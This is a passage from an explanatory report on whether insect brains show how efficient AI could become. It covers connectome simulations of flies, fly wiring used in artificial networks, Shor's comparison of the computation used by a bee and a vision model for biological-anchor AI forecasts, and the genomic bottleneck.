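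Good predictions required both the map and the training. A network with the right wiring but random values for the 734 numbers was mostly right about which cells respond more strongly to brightening, but it did badly on the direction of motion. A trained network built only from which cell types connect to which, without the wiring of individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

Even with both, the 50 copies found different solutions. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion. The T4c cells in some copies did too, but in a second group they responded to downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The three groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.30, 5.32 and 5.36 respectively, so a network can do nearly as well as the most realistic ones while working differently from the fly's brain. Copies with lower errors still tended to be more realistic.

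This model also supports the use of point neurons. Almost every neuron in it is a single unit that adds up its inputs, except CT1, the large cell with about 1,400 nearly independent parts, which the team divided into separate units. But the neurons need different properties. When the team gave all exciting cells one set of properties, all inhibiting cells another and the few mixed cells a third, the predictions were as poor as those of a network with random properties. Shiu's identical neurons were good enough to predict whether a fly extends its proboscis, but detecting motion requires neurons that respond at different speeds.

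A correct prediction also doesn't mean that the model's neurons work as real ones do. Groschner and colleagues found that a real T4 cell multiplies its inputs. The neurons in Lappalainen's model can only add theirs, yet its T4 cells still became selective for direction, mainly because inhibition from another cell type arrives at different times for different directions of motion. A model can therefore match the responses of real cells while lacking a computation that happens inside them. The match shows only that the network could do its job without that computation.

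The method probably worked partly because the fly's wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits. They kept only the map of which units were connected and retrained everything else. When 10% of the possible connections existed, activity in the retrained network matched the original with a correlation of 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation was 0.38, because a dense network can solve the same task in many more ways.

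### Adding a body

The male map lets researchers follow signals from the brain to the legs, and simulations of the nerve cord have already identified a small circuit that produces the rhythm of walking. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) activated the simulated neurons that carry commands down from the brain, one at a time. The strongest driver of rhythmic leg activity was DNg100, a neuron already known to trigger walking. They then removed cells from the simulation until they reached the smallest circuit that still produced a rhythm, which has one inhibitory neuron and two excitatory ones. A result like this could help an engineer because it reduces a map of thousands of cells to a mechanism simple enough to write down.

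In November 2026, at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in Washington, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, which led the work on the male map, presented a model that goes further. According to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the team connected a map of the nerve cord to a detailed model of the fly's body, including the 96 leg muscles and thousands of bristles and other sensors, and used machine learning to fill in what the map leaves out. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons that help adjust a fly's gait showed activity patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn. The team had not yet released the model, so other researchers couldn't test it.

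However, machine learning can make a simulated fly body walk convincingly with almost any network controlling it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the 302 neurons of the *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly. They sent readings from the fly's joints through random connections to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's, because all the learning happened in the trained network.

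They made the model in response to a wave of similar projects. Two weeks before they posted it, the San Francisco company Eon Systems said that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and it published a video in which that brain seemed to control a simulated body. Eon explains that a small number of neurons in its brain simulation influence body controllers that it trained separately to imitate real flies, so most of the skill in moving comes from the controllers. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 simulation and is now Eon's head of engineering, said in The Transmitter's article *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

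Ordinary artificial networks can also reproduce fly behavior, and even some of the fly's brain signals. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026), small recurrent networks without fly wiring control a simulated fly that explores with no outside reward. One of the 20 training methods produced a controller whose internal activity predicted the direction of the fly's turns about 8 to 15 seconds ahead, as activity in one region of a real fly's brain does. Behavior that looks like a fly's is therefore weak evidence that a model works like a fly's brain.

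### Flies playing video games

Programmers were posting videos of "fly brains" playing games within days after Google and Janelia announced the male map in early September 2026. Gizmodo (2026) describes two of them. In Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game Doom, each frame stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons, and a program translates neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells to imitate how a fly learns from punishment. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls. Another simulated fly seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which the player cuts blocks in time with music.

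Mineault examined the projects with public code and concluded that most don't run a full loop from the fly's senses to its movements. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it was overtrained on one song and failed on others. It made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths with standard machine learning methods. Mineault says the fly's wiring is then irrelevant.

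A fly brain can seem to play a song without any relevant skill. Suppose the song has 500 moments at which the player must move left or right, and a program decides each move from a weighted sum of the activity of 815 motor neurons, the number in the walking-machine project. Getting every move right means solving 500 equations with 815 unknown weights, and an exact solution exists as long as the activity differs enough from moment to moment. A random network would do as well as a fly's, because the weights only store the moves for that song and would be useless for another.

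Without that trained layer, the simulated fly can't use its skills in the game. A programmer decides which sensory neurons a pixel stimulates and which button a motor neuron presses, and the fly's circuits didn't evolve for either pairing. The Doom project's dopamine signal, meant as punishment, also teaches the simulated fly nothing unless the programmer adds a learning rule. In a real fly, dopamine changes the synapses that store memories, but in Shiu's model, whose parameters the project uses, connections never change and dopamine cells only excite their targets.

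The games are a fun way to get people interested in neuroscience, as Mineault says. To show that the fly's algorithms were responsible, researchers would need to compare the system with a shuffled connectome trained in the same way, and test it on a game or song not used in training.

### Does fly wiring make better artificial networks?

*Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the wiring diagram of a fly larva's brain as the fixed middle of an artificial network. An image enters through the larva's 430 sensory neurons, activity circulates through the brain for a few steps, and the answer comes from 218 output neurons. Training changes only the weights that lead into and out of the brain. The network scored 98% on handwritten digits and 58% on the CIFAR-10 photos, compared with 97% and 52% for a network with the same number of trainable weights.

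The reported size of 3,000 neurons and 65,000 weights leaves out most of the network's weights. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and connecting each of them to 430 sensory neurons takes about 1.3 million trained weights, 20 times as many as come from the larva. For the digit images, these connections take about 340,000 weights. The digit classifier by Bazhenov and colleagues, described earlier, did about as well on digits with fewer weights in total. On CIFAR-10, the larva network's 58% is far below what ordinary image networks reach.

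The comparison network was also unusually weak, because its middle layer had random, untrained weights. That is a reasonable baseline for testing whether the larva's wiring is better than an arbitrary fixed layer, and the larva's network did score six points higher on CIFAR-10. But signals circulate through the larva's network several times and pass through the comparison network only once, so the gap may come from the repeated processing. To separate the effect of the wiring from that of the repetition, the team would have needed to test a version with the larva's connections shuffled, which they didn't do.

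Their chess results have a similar weakness. A version of the network with about 2 million parameters solved 91.7% of a set of chess puzzles, more than an ordinary network with 9 million. But the smaller network used a conventional search program that looked several moves ahead, and the larger one did not.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, ran the missing control on the male map. They kept the pattern of 25.6 million connections, ignored the number of synapses in each and whether they excite or inhibit, and trained a new strength for every connection. For comparison, they made rewired networks by repeatedly swapping the targets of two connections. Every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but fewer than 1% of the original connections remained.

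One task was to add two whole numbers with a sum of at most 100. The network trained on 3,584 such sums and then answered 792 new ones. The other task was to describe signals received through the fly's leg neurons, using a vocabulary of 100 words to form phrases such as "strong pressure on the right middle leg". In the test, the network saw pairs of scenes that contained the same two events in opposite orders and had to match each scene with its description.

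| Network | New sums correct | Scene pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 92.77% | 61.59% |
| Rewired | 67.93% | 44.17% |
| Fully connected, equal number of weights | not tested | 8.72% |
| Guessing | about 1% | 16.67% |

The advantage over rewired networks looks real. Three of the four training runs with fly wiring scored at least 96% on addition and the fourth scored 79%, while the best of the eight rewired runs scored 72%. On the language task, the team tried four arrangements of which neurons received the words and which gave the answers, and fly wiring scored higher in all four. In one arrangement, fly wiring scored 71% and beat all 20 rewired networks tested, which averaged 47%.

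The fully connected network is a much less convincing comparison, because it did worse than guessing. A network with 25.6 million weights should be able to learn a 100-word language, so the training probably didn't suit it. Cho and colleagues chose the training settings while developing the fly network, then reused them for the fully connected one. The fully connected network also had only 5,058 units, and just 24 of them received the leg signals, compared with 2,837 neurons in the fly network. The study didn't test a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and it didn't test any ordinary network on addition.

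The fly network is also an inefficient way to add. It updates itself 64 times per sum, and each update uses all 25.6 million connections. One sum therefore takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, while a computer chip adds two numbers in one operation.

Even the advantage over the rewired networks may not depend on the details of the fly's wiring. About 30% of the fly's connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with only 0.5% in the rewired networks. Rewiring also breaks up clusters of neurons that connect mainly to each other. A random network with the right share of two-way connections and clusters might do as well as the fly's. If so, engineers could get the benefit with a simple rule, without a map of the fly's wiring. Cho and colleagues say comparisons of this kind are the next step.

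Other studies disagree about whether fly wiring helps at all. In one that Cho and colleagues cite, an apparent advantage of the fly's visual wiring largely disappeared when the fly and random networks started from the same initial values and each neuron had the same number of connections in both. In another, small pieces of the fly connectome performed about as well as random networks, but coped better with the loss of neurons and used their total connection strength more efficiently.

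To judge how much efficiency the fly's wiring could add, we would need to know how much larger a random network has to be to match it. If a random network needed ten times as many connections to reach 93% on addition, the fly's wiring would save a factor of ten in connections on that task. Cho and colleagues compared networks of only one size, so their gap of 25 percentage points could correspond to a factor of two or a factor of 100. The result would also apply only to networks that resemble the fly's. AI developers don't connect their units at random, so a starting point that beats random wiring may be no better than the designs they already use.

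Shiu's shuffled simulations show that the fly's wiring matters for the fly's own tasks. Those simulations used no training, which suggests that the wiring itself holds solutions to problems such as when to extend the proboscis. The networks that add and describe scenes had to learn all their connection strengths from scratch, so the fly's wiring gave them at most a helpful layout.

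## How does a bee compare with a vision model in computation used?

There seems to be only one careful comparison of a bee and an AI model on the same task that counts the computation used by both. Eleni Shor made it in 2021 as an intern at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Shor estimated that a bee uses about 20 billion FLOP to decide which of four pictures matches a sample, while an image-recognition network uses about 20 million for a similar decision. By these estimates, the bee uses about 1,000 times as much computation as the model, whereas the argument from insect brains assumes that it uses less. However, several steps in the comparison are rough, and the figure for the model is badly wrong.

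### Why forecasters wanted the number

Shor was checking a forecast, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the forecast on biological anchors. Cotra took an estimate of the human brain's computation, assumed that a transformative model would need roughly as much to run, calculated how much computation training a model of that size would take, and estimated when somebody could afford it.

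The method needs an exchange rate between the computation that animal brains and AI models use for the same job. If models typically need a tenth as much as animals, a model as capable as a person should need about a tenth of the computation a human brain uses, and it should arrive sooner than if the two needed equal amounts. Cotra's evidence for an exchange rate near one included the claim that vision models do about as well as bees on visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Shor set out to test that claim.

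The result depends heavily on the task chosen. Shor gives the example of adding two numbers, which uses much of a person's brain for a second or two but takes a computer one FLOP. By that test, brains are quadrillions of times less efficient. Arithmetic is a poor basis for a forecast, though, because people did not evolve to add. A task that evolution did prepare the animal for biases the comparison the other way, because the animal starts out knowing much of the answer. Shor chose few-shot learning, in which the learner gets only a handful of examples of each new category, as a middle ground, and because researchers had already tested both bees and AI models on it. Shor admits that the theoretical case for this choice is not very strong.

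### From neurons and synapses to FLOP/s

To estimate the bee's computation, Shor borrowed a method from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, another report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered several ways to estimate the brain's computation and gave the most weight to imitating its mechanisms, which involves counting the signals that pass between neurons and estimating how many FLOP a program would need to reproduce the effect of each one.

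The first part of the computation happens at the synapses. A human brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion of them, and Carlsmith assumes that a spike arrives at each one between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Many older estimates used 100 times per second, but by one calculation an average of only 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Each arriving spike takes between 1 FLOP, for adding the strength of the synapse to the cell's voltage, and 100 FLOP, to allow for effects that unfold over time and anything else this simple model leaves out. Multiplying the three ranges gives 10 trillion to 100 quadrillion FLOP/s.

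The other main use of computation is working out when each neuron fires. The simplest standard model of a neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, and a more detailed one that tracks the cell's ion channels takes about 1.2 million. Shor used a range of 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron. Carlsmith expects the same overall estimate to cover learning, and he thinks a quadrillion FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain, given the right software.

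Shor kept Carlsmith's figures for each cell and each spike but used a bee's one million neurons and one billion synapses. Each central value is the midpoint of its range in orders of magnitude.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| All synapses, FLOP/s | 100 million | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
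| All neurons, FLOP/s | 100 million | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| **Whole bee brain, FLOP/s** | **200 million** | **13 billion** | **1.1 trillion** |

A graphics chip that Carlsmith priced at around $10,000 in 2020 performs about 100 trillion FLOP/s, which is 7,700 times the central estimate for a bee.

Using values from human neurons for bee neurons is a guess, as Shor says. Small animals tend to process what they see faster than large ones, so bee neurons may fire more often. If they fired three times per second instead of 0.3, the central estimate would triple to 40 billion.

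Like the estimates for single neurons, this total is at best an upper bound on the useful computation. Carlsmith was estimating how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which doesn't show how few bricks would be enough. He mentions a neuron that helps locusts dodge approaching objects. Its complicated tree of branches seems to perform a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly.

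### What the bees did

The bee results come from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. Shor chose it over others, including one in which bees learned human faces and one in which they told Monets from Picassos, because its pictures were the most like those in AI benchmarks.

A bee entered a maze by flying through a hole in a sample picture. She then saw four more pictures through a transparent wall, each with a tube in the middle, and the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. Zhang's team counted the first tube she landed on as her choice. The four training pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape, and at this stage the right answer was always identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They did as well with two new sets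 of pictures (62% and 61%).

In the next test, the one that interested Shor, the sample was one of the training pictures, but none of the four options was identical to it. The bee had to choose a different picture of the same kind of thing. Nobody had trained the bees to do this, but they did it about 60% of the time, even when all four options were new.

In AI terms, this is a four-way, one-shot task, with four categories, one example of each, and one further picture to assign. The bees had some help, because the sample was always a picture they had already matched many times. The landscapes were also darker than everything else in all four sets, at 86 to 89 lux against 96 to 113, and all had blue sky above a horizon, so a bee could have picked them out without recognizing a landscape. Zhang and colleagues showed that color wasn't essential, because bees could match color pictures to gray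 versions, and they concluded that the bees probably combined several simple features. This is still classification, but it may be easier than the kind used in AI benchmarks.

### The model, and a mistake in its favor

Shor estimated that the bee, which has poor eyesight, saw each of the four pictures at about 20 × 20 pixels, and therefore looked for AI results on similarly small images. The closest match was CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of 32 × 32 photos in 100 categories. A model is trained on some of the categories and tested on 20 others. In each test task, it gets one labeled photo from each of five categories and has to assign new photos to them.

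Shor chose a model that Lee, Maji and colleagues had built for this kind of task in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019). A network called ResNet-12 turns each photo into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses the few labeled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. The model scored 72.8% on five options. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% on four options was equivalent to about 55% on five. A cruder calculation gives a similar result. If a bee knows the answer some of the time and otherwise guesses, 60% on four options means that she knows it 47% of the time, which would give her 57% on five. The model was clearly more accurate, but Shor thought Zhang's pictures were somewhat harder, since two of the four categories were flowers, and treated the two scores as roughly comparable.

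Shor estimated the bee's computation by assuming that a third of its brain was involved, or about 4 billion FLOP/s, and that a decision took five seconds. This gives 20 billion FLOP per decision.

To estimate the model's computation, Shor started from a related network, ResNet-18, which takes about 500 million operations on a larger image, and scaled down for the smaller number of layers and pixels to get 20 million. Shor noted that counting the operations directly would be more accurate. ResNet-12 has fewer layers than ResNet-18, but they are wider, and it processes the image at full resolution for longer. It also has more parameters, 12.4 million against 11.5 million, according to *Matching Feature Sets for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022). *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) reports 525 million multiply-accumulates,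 each one multiplication and one addition, for a ResNet-12 on 32 × 32 images. Adding up the layers that Lee and colleagues describe gives almost exactly the same number. So the model needs about a billion FLOP per image, and Shor's count was too low by a factor of 26, or 52 if the multiplication and the addition count separately.

That seems to undermine the result, but a second problem partly offsets it. ResNet-12 is much more accurate than the bees, so a network that used less computation would have been a better match. Lee and colleagues report results for one with four layers and about 113,000 parameters. It scored 55.5%, the same accuracy that Shor's conversion gives the bees, and uses about 14 million multiply-accumulates, or 28 million FLOP, per image. Shor's figure of 20 million is therefore roughly right for a model that performs like a bee, though far too low for ResNet-12.

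One more correction favors the bee. Shor counted the computation for a single image, but the bee's five seconds cover the sample and all four options. A model doing the same task would have to process five images, which takes about 140 million FLOP for the four-layer network and 5.3 billion for ResNet-12. With Shor's figure for the bee, she uses 140 times as much computation as the small network and about four times as much as the large one.

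### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

The bee figure could easily be wrong by more than either of those gaps. The table changes one of Shor's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption about the bee | FLOP per choice | Compared with the four-layer network (55.5% accurate) | Compared with ResNet-12 (72.8% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's own | 20 billion | 140 times | 4 times |
| She decides in 1 second | 4 billion | 30 times | 0.8 times |
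| She takes 30 seconds | 120 billion | 850 times | 23 times |
| Her whole brain is involved | 65 billion | 460 times | 12 times |
| 1% of her brain is involved | 650 million | 5 times | 0.1 times |
| 2,000 FLOP/s per neuron, including its synapses | 3.3 billion | 24 times | 0.6 times |
| 10 million FLOP/s per neuron | 17 trillion | 120,000 times | 3,200 times |
| 10 billion FLOP/s per neuron | 17 quadrillion | 120 million times | 3.2 million times |

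Zhang's team didn't report how long a decision took. Shor reasoned that about 20 visits in a ten-minute test left at most 30 seconds for each, then somewhat arbitrarily picked five seconds per decision. A bee that decides as soon as she sees the options might need only one second.

The share of the brain to count is even harder to pin down. Shor described the mushroom bodies as mostly responsible for visual processing and learning, and used a third because they take up about that much of the brain. But the optic lobes hold about half of a bee's neurons, so 80% or more would be easier to defend if every part involved counts. One could also argue for far less. In a similar calculation for people, Carlsmith guessed that recognizing images takes up 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex, because the cortex does many other things at the same time. A bee in a maze also has to steer, hold her height and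 avoid the walls while she looks at the pictures.

The amount of computation assumed per neuron changes the comparison most by far. The last two rows use Carlsmith's range for deep networks that imitate single neurons, with the rat cell described earlier setting the top of the range. If the complexity of real neurons explains how a bee does so much with a million of them, its algorithms look worse, because it would be using at least 100,000 times as much computation as a network that performs as well. Carlsmith, however, doubts that such figures measure useful work.

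The bee uses less computation than the four-layer network only if we assume that her neurons are simple, that she decides quickly and that she uses a small share of her brain. With 2,000 FLOP/s per neuron, one second and 1% of the brain, she would use 20 million FLOP, a seventh of what the network uses. These assumptions aren't absurd, and the fly simulations described earlier give some support to the first. But because the bee's advantage depends on all three uncertain assumptions, this task is poor evidence that bees have much better algorithms.

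### Comparing what it took to learn

Shor compared only the computation used to make a choice, but we can also roughly compare the computation used to learn. At 10 billion FLOP/s, a bee that lives for six weeks performs about 36 quadrillion FLOP in her lifetime.

Lee and colleagues give enough detail to work out the computation used to train the model. Training used 21 rounds of 1,000 small tasks with 55 images each, or 1.16 million images counting repeats. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as only processing it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. The total is about 3.6 quadrillion FLOP, a tenth of the bee's lifetime figure.

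A factor of ten means little here, because the bee also spent those six weeks learning to fly, forage and find her way home, and the model's figure leaves out the runs its designers used to settle on the recipe. In the maze alone, over 80 visits of up to 30 seconds, the bee used at most 24 trillion FLOP, or about 0.7% of the model's total. She also started with a visual system that evolution had already shaped, which may be equivalent to most of the model's training.

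The evidence that bees need fewer examples looks more solid. The model trained on 48,000 photos from 80 categories and did 21,000 practice tasks of the same kind as its test. The bees had about 80 rewarded visits with four pictures, and those visits taught them a different task, matching identical pictures. Shor thought this was perhaps the most important way the comparison was unfair to bees.

Even so, once its practice is over, the model learns the new categories from one photo each, as the bee does. Wibowo and colleagues put a network of this sort on a tiny, low-power chip, where it learns a new category from five photos in about a quarter of a second. The chip runs the photos through a network that no longer changes, averages the results and stores the average. The fly's memory for smells also has a fixed early stage and does its fast learning at the end. Shor suggested that a bee's learning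 during her life is more like a large language model picking up a task from examples in its prompt than like the model's training. If so, the bee's sample efficiency depends on how much she already knew, and we can't tell that from the 80 visits.

### The specialist and the generalist

Shor's comparison drew several objections. The most important came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the comparison for his *Alignment Newsletter*. Lee's network can do only one task, while a bee uses the same eyes and much of the same brain to judge distance, detect movement, land and navigate. We would expect a system built for one task to beat an animal that evolved to do many, so a gap in the model's favor is partly due to its specialization.

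Shah added that bees may also be more general classifiers, since the network would probably fail on drawings or stylized pictures and bees presumably wouldn't. Another commenter remembered bees as surprisingly bad with abstract shapes, but Shor replied that they are fairly good. In one experiment, bees sorted abstract figures by symmetry with about 85% accuracy.

His other point was about motivation. A bee might recognize the right picture 90% of the time but land on it only 60% of the time because she wanted to do something else. Zhang's results fit this idea. The bees scored 60% when the right answer was identical to the sample and about 60% when it only belonged to the same category. If recognizing the category had been the hard part, the second score should have been lower. Something else seems to have limited both scores. Shor attributed this to the poor view, since the options were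 small and some distance away. Under either explanation, 60% understates how well bees can classify, so the fair comparison is with a more accurate network than the four-layer one. That would move the comparison toward the ResNet-12 column of the table, where Shor's assumptions give a gap of only four.

Shah guessed that all this should shrink Shor's factor of 1,000 by about 50, which would mean that a transformative model needs about a twentieth of the human brain's computation. He called the guess wild, and nobody has a good way to check it. But it is interesting to apply it to the corrected figures. Dividing by 50 leaves the four-layer network about three times cheaper than the bee and makes ResNet-12 about 13 times more expensive. Given the uncertainties, that is a tie. (It may be a little generous to the bee, because Shah's 50 already includes something for motivation.)

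A fairer comparison would match the bee with an AI system that also performs many different tasks, but no such comparison exists yet. One reader suggested testing how much of a bee's whole behavior engineers could reproduce by combining existing AI programs in a drone, then counting the computation the drone used.

Readers also raised milder objections to the model's side of the comparison. Engineers can often remove many of a network's weights, or store them less precisely, with little loss of accuracy. Wibowo and colleagues also replaced ResNet-12 with a slimmer design that took 149 million multiply-accumulates instead of 525 million, and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy on a related benchmark. Such savings would increase the machines' advantage. Another reader wondered whether such blurry pictures contained enough information for anyone to do well. They probably do, since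 the best models had reached about 90% on CIFAR-FS, as Shor pointed out.

### What Shor changed in the forecast

Taken at face value, a factor of 1,000 means a transformative model could run on a thousandth of the human brain's computation, or 10 billion to 100 trillion FLOP/s. When Shor put this into Cotra's forecasting model and changed nothing else, the median date for transformative AI moved from around 2050 to around 2035.

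Shor advised against a 15-year change because the bee estimate was too uncertain, and suggested moving the date only to 2045. Shah's factor of 20 also led him to a date of about 2045. With the corrected counts and Shah's allowance for the bee's other skills, the exchange rate is close to one, so the bee comparison would give no reason to move the date. Later progress in AI is much better evidence about that date than any comparison with bees.

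Shor also took the result as mild support for biological anchors, because a gap of three orders of magnitude is not much larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates. That test is lenient, since Shor's range for the computation a neuron does covers four orders of magnitude by itself. The method would have passed if the bee had used a hundred times less computation than the model or a hundred thousand times more. Unless bee neurons do very little computation, though, the comparison does rule out the idea that bees recognize pictures with thousands of times less computation than machines.

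Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Shor had hoped to see one with more general models, such as CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. Scores on the original benchmark, CIFAR-FS, later improved modestly. The best ResNet-12 score in *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) was 75.5%, compared with 72.8% for the version Shor used. A network with about three times as many parameters reached 77%.

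Testing current models on the bees' task would not take much work. Researchers could shrink the 16 color pictures from Zhang's team to 20 × 20 pixels and give the same choices the bees faced to a range of models, including small ones that engineers have cut down as far as possible. They could then measure whether the bees or the models had harder pictures, instead of guessing. Measuring the bee's computation would be more difficult, because it requires recording how long she takes to decide and how many of her neurons are processing the pictures while she does.

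## How much of an insect's ability is inherited rather than learned?

Insects seem to inherit most of their abilities, which weakens the argument that their brains show how efficient AI could become. The bees in Zhang's picture-matching maze needed only about 80 rewarded visits, but natural selection had been shaping nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years before those bees hatched. If evolution did most of the training, insects show that a small network can perform a skill with little computation, but not that producing such a network takes little computation.

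### Competent from the start

The best-known version of this objection is *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), which argues that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, so even a perfect learning algorithm would have very little data to work with in that time. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

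Zador says that most of what insects do is innate too, but he gives no number and cites no insect experiment. His evolutionary argument fits insects well, though. Suppose two species are equally skilled as adults, but one starts life at 98% of that skill and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. A worker bee that lives for six weeks can't spend a month learning to fly. Learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance, for example because the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

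### What fits in a genome

Whatever an animal inherits has to fit in its genome, and Zador shows that the wiring diagram of a large brain is too big to fit. Each base (letter) of DNA has four possible values, so it holds two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 quadrillion bits. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, and a short rule can wire a very large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size.

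The same calculation for smaller animals gives much smaller mismatches. The worm and human rows mostly use Zador's figures.

| | Synapses | Bits needed to list them | Most bits the genome can hold | Size of list compared with genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 7,000 | 58,000 | 200 million | 1/3,400 |
| Fruit fly (male) | 125 million | 2.2 billion | about 280 million | 8 times |
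| Honeybee | 1 billion | 20 billion | 460 million | 43 times |
| Human | 100 trillion | 3.7 quadrillion | 6 billion | 600,000 times |

Listing every synapse in a bee's brain would take only about 43 times as much information as her genome can hold. That figure understates the shortfall because much of the genome does other jobs, such as building wings, but it also overstates it because several synapses often join the same two neurons, and the list needs to name each pair only once. Counted this way, the male fly's 25.6 million connections would take about 440 million bits, or 1.6 times what its genome can hold.

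Fairly simple rules could close gaps of this size. The fly's brain is very repetitive, and *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts 131,811 of its neurons into 8,453 types. Some wiring also needs very few instructions. For example, a rule that each Kenyon cell connects to about six smell channels at random covers 12,000 connections.

A bee's genome is therefore too small to list the bee's synapses, but it could still encode inherited skills. Its 460 million bits are enough to store the equivalent of a trained vision network. ResNet-12, the image network that beat the bees in the last section, has 12.4 million parameters, which take up about 400 million bits at the usual 32 bits each. The four-layer network that matched the bees takes up less than 4 million bits, under 1% of the bee's genome.

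*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), a theoretical preprint, predicts that animals with tighter genomic limits should depend more on learning after birth. If so, bees should inherit a much larger share of their abilities than people do. But genome size is a crude measure of how much an animal can inherit. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, and the extra DNA is unlikely to encode a detailed plan of its brain.

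### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can produce an artificial network that works before it has learned anything. They used a small "genomic" network to set the weights of a much larger network, which did a task. Each unit in the larger network has a label of ones and zeros, loosely like the surface molecules that help cells recognize each other. The genomic network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

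The team alternated between training the large network briefly on the task and training the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights. The genomic network's imperfect copy then became the large network's starting point for the next round. The table shows how well the large network performed with weights straight from the genomic network.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before any further training | Score after ordinary training |
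|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each task, and the digit network scored the same when the team shuffled its weights. The method also worked for two video games. The network played one of them almost perfectly from the start, at up to about 3,500-fold compression.

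Compression sometimes improved behavior. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run, and ordinary training often taught it to tumble on its head or slide on its back. Cheetahs that started from compressed weights ran normally. They also adapted much faster when the team increased gravity by 50%. Cheetahs that started from uncompressed weights first had to unlearn the tumbling and sliding.

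The large compression factors are partly due to starting networks that were larger than necessary. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network with a single layer of 7,840 weights can score 93% on the digits. The genomic network that scored 94% has 1,973 parameters, so it is 322 times smaller than its starting network but only about four times smaller than a simple network that does nearly as well.

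The compressed networks started with a higher score than a network with random weights, but then improved at the same rate. A network that started with the compressed digit weights learned to recognize clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. Transfer worked better from the more varied CIFAR-10 photos to pictures of house numbers, where the compressed weights helped as much as the full set.

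The method also didn't save any computation. Once the genomic network has written the weights, the digit network is the same size as before and takes as many operations to read a digit. Training took more images than usual. The team ran 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, or 5 million images, while ordinary training took about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million. These counts leave out the work of training the genomic network. A small genome lets a skill be stored and passed on compactly, but finding the skill still takes work. Evolution also had a harder job than this method, which passes what a network learns in its lifetime directly into the next generation's genome, as bees cannot.

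Other experiments have used rules closer to biology. Barabási and colleagues gave each unit a set of simulated genes that depended on its position, and the genes of two units determined the strength of their connection. Their network scored over 80% on the digits with only about 150 adjustable numbers, 4,000 times fewer than the full set of weights. But a standard baseline that builds the weights from random patterns did about as well for its size. The network's score may therefore have more to do with how little information it takes to recognize digits than with the value of gene-like rules.

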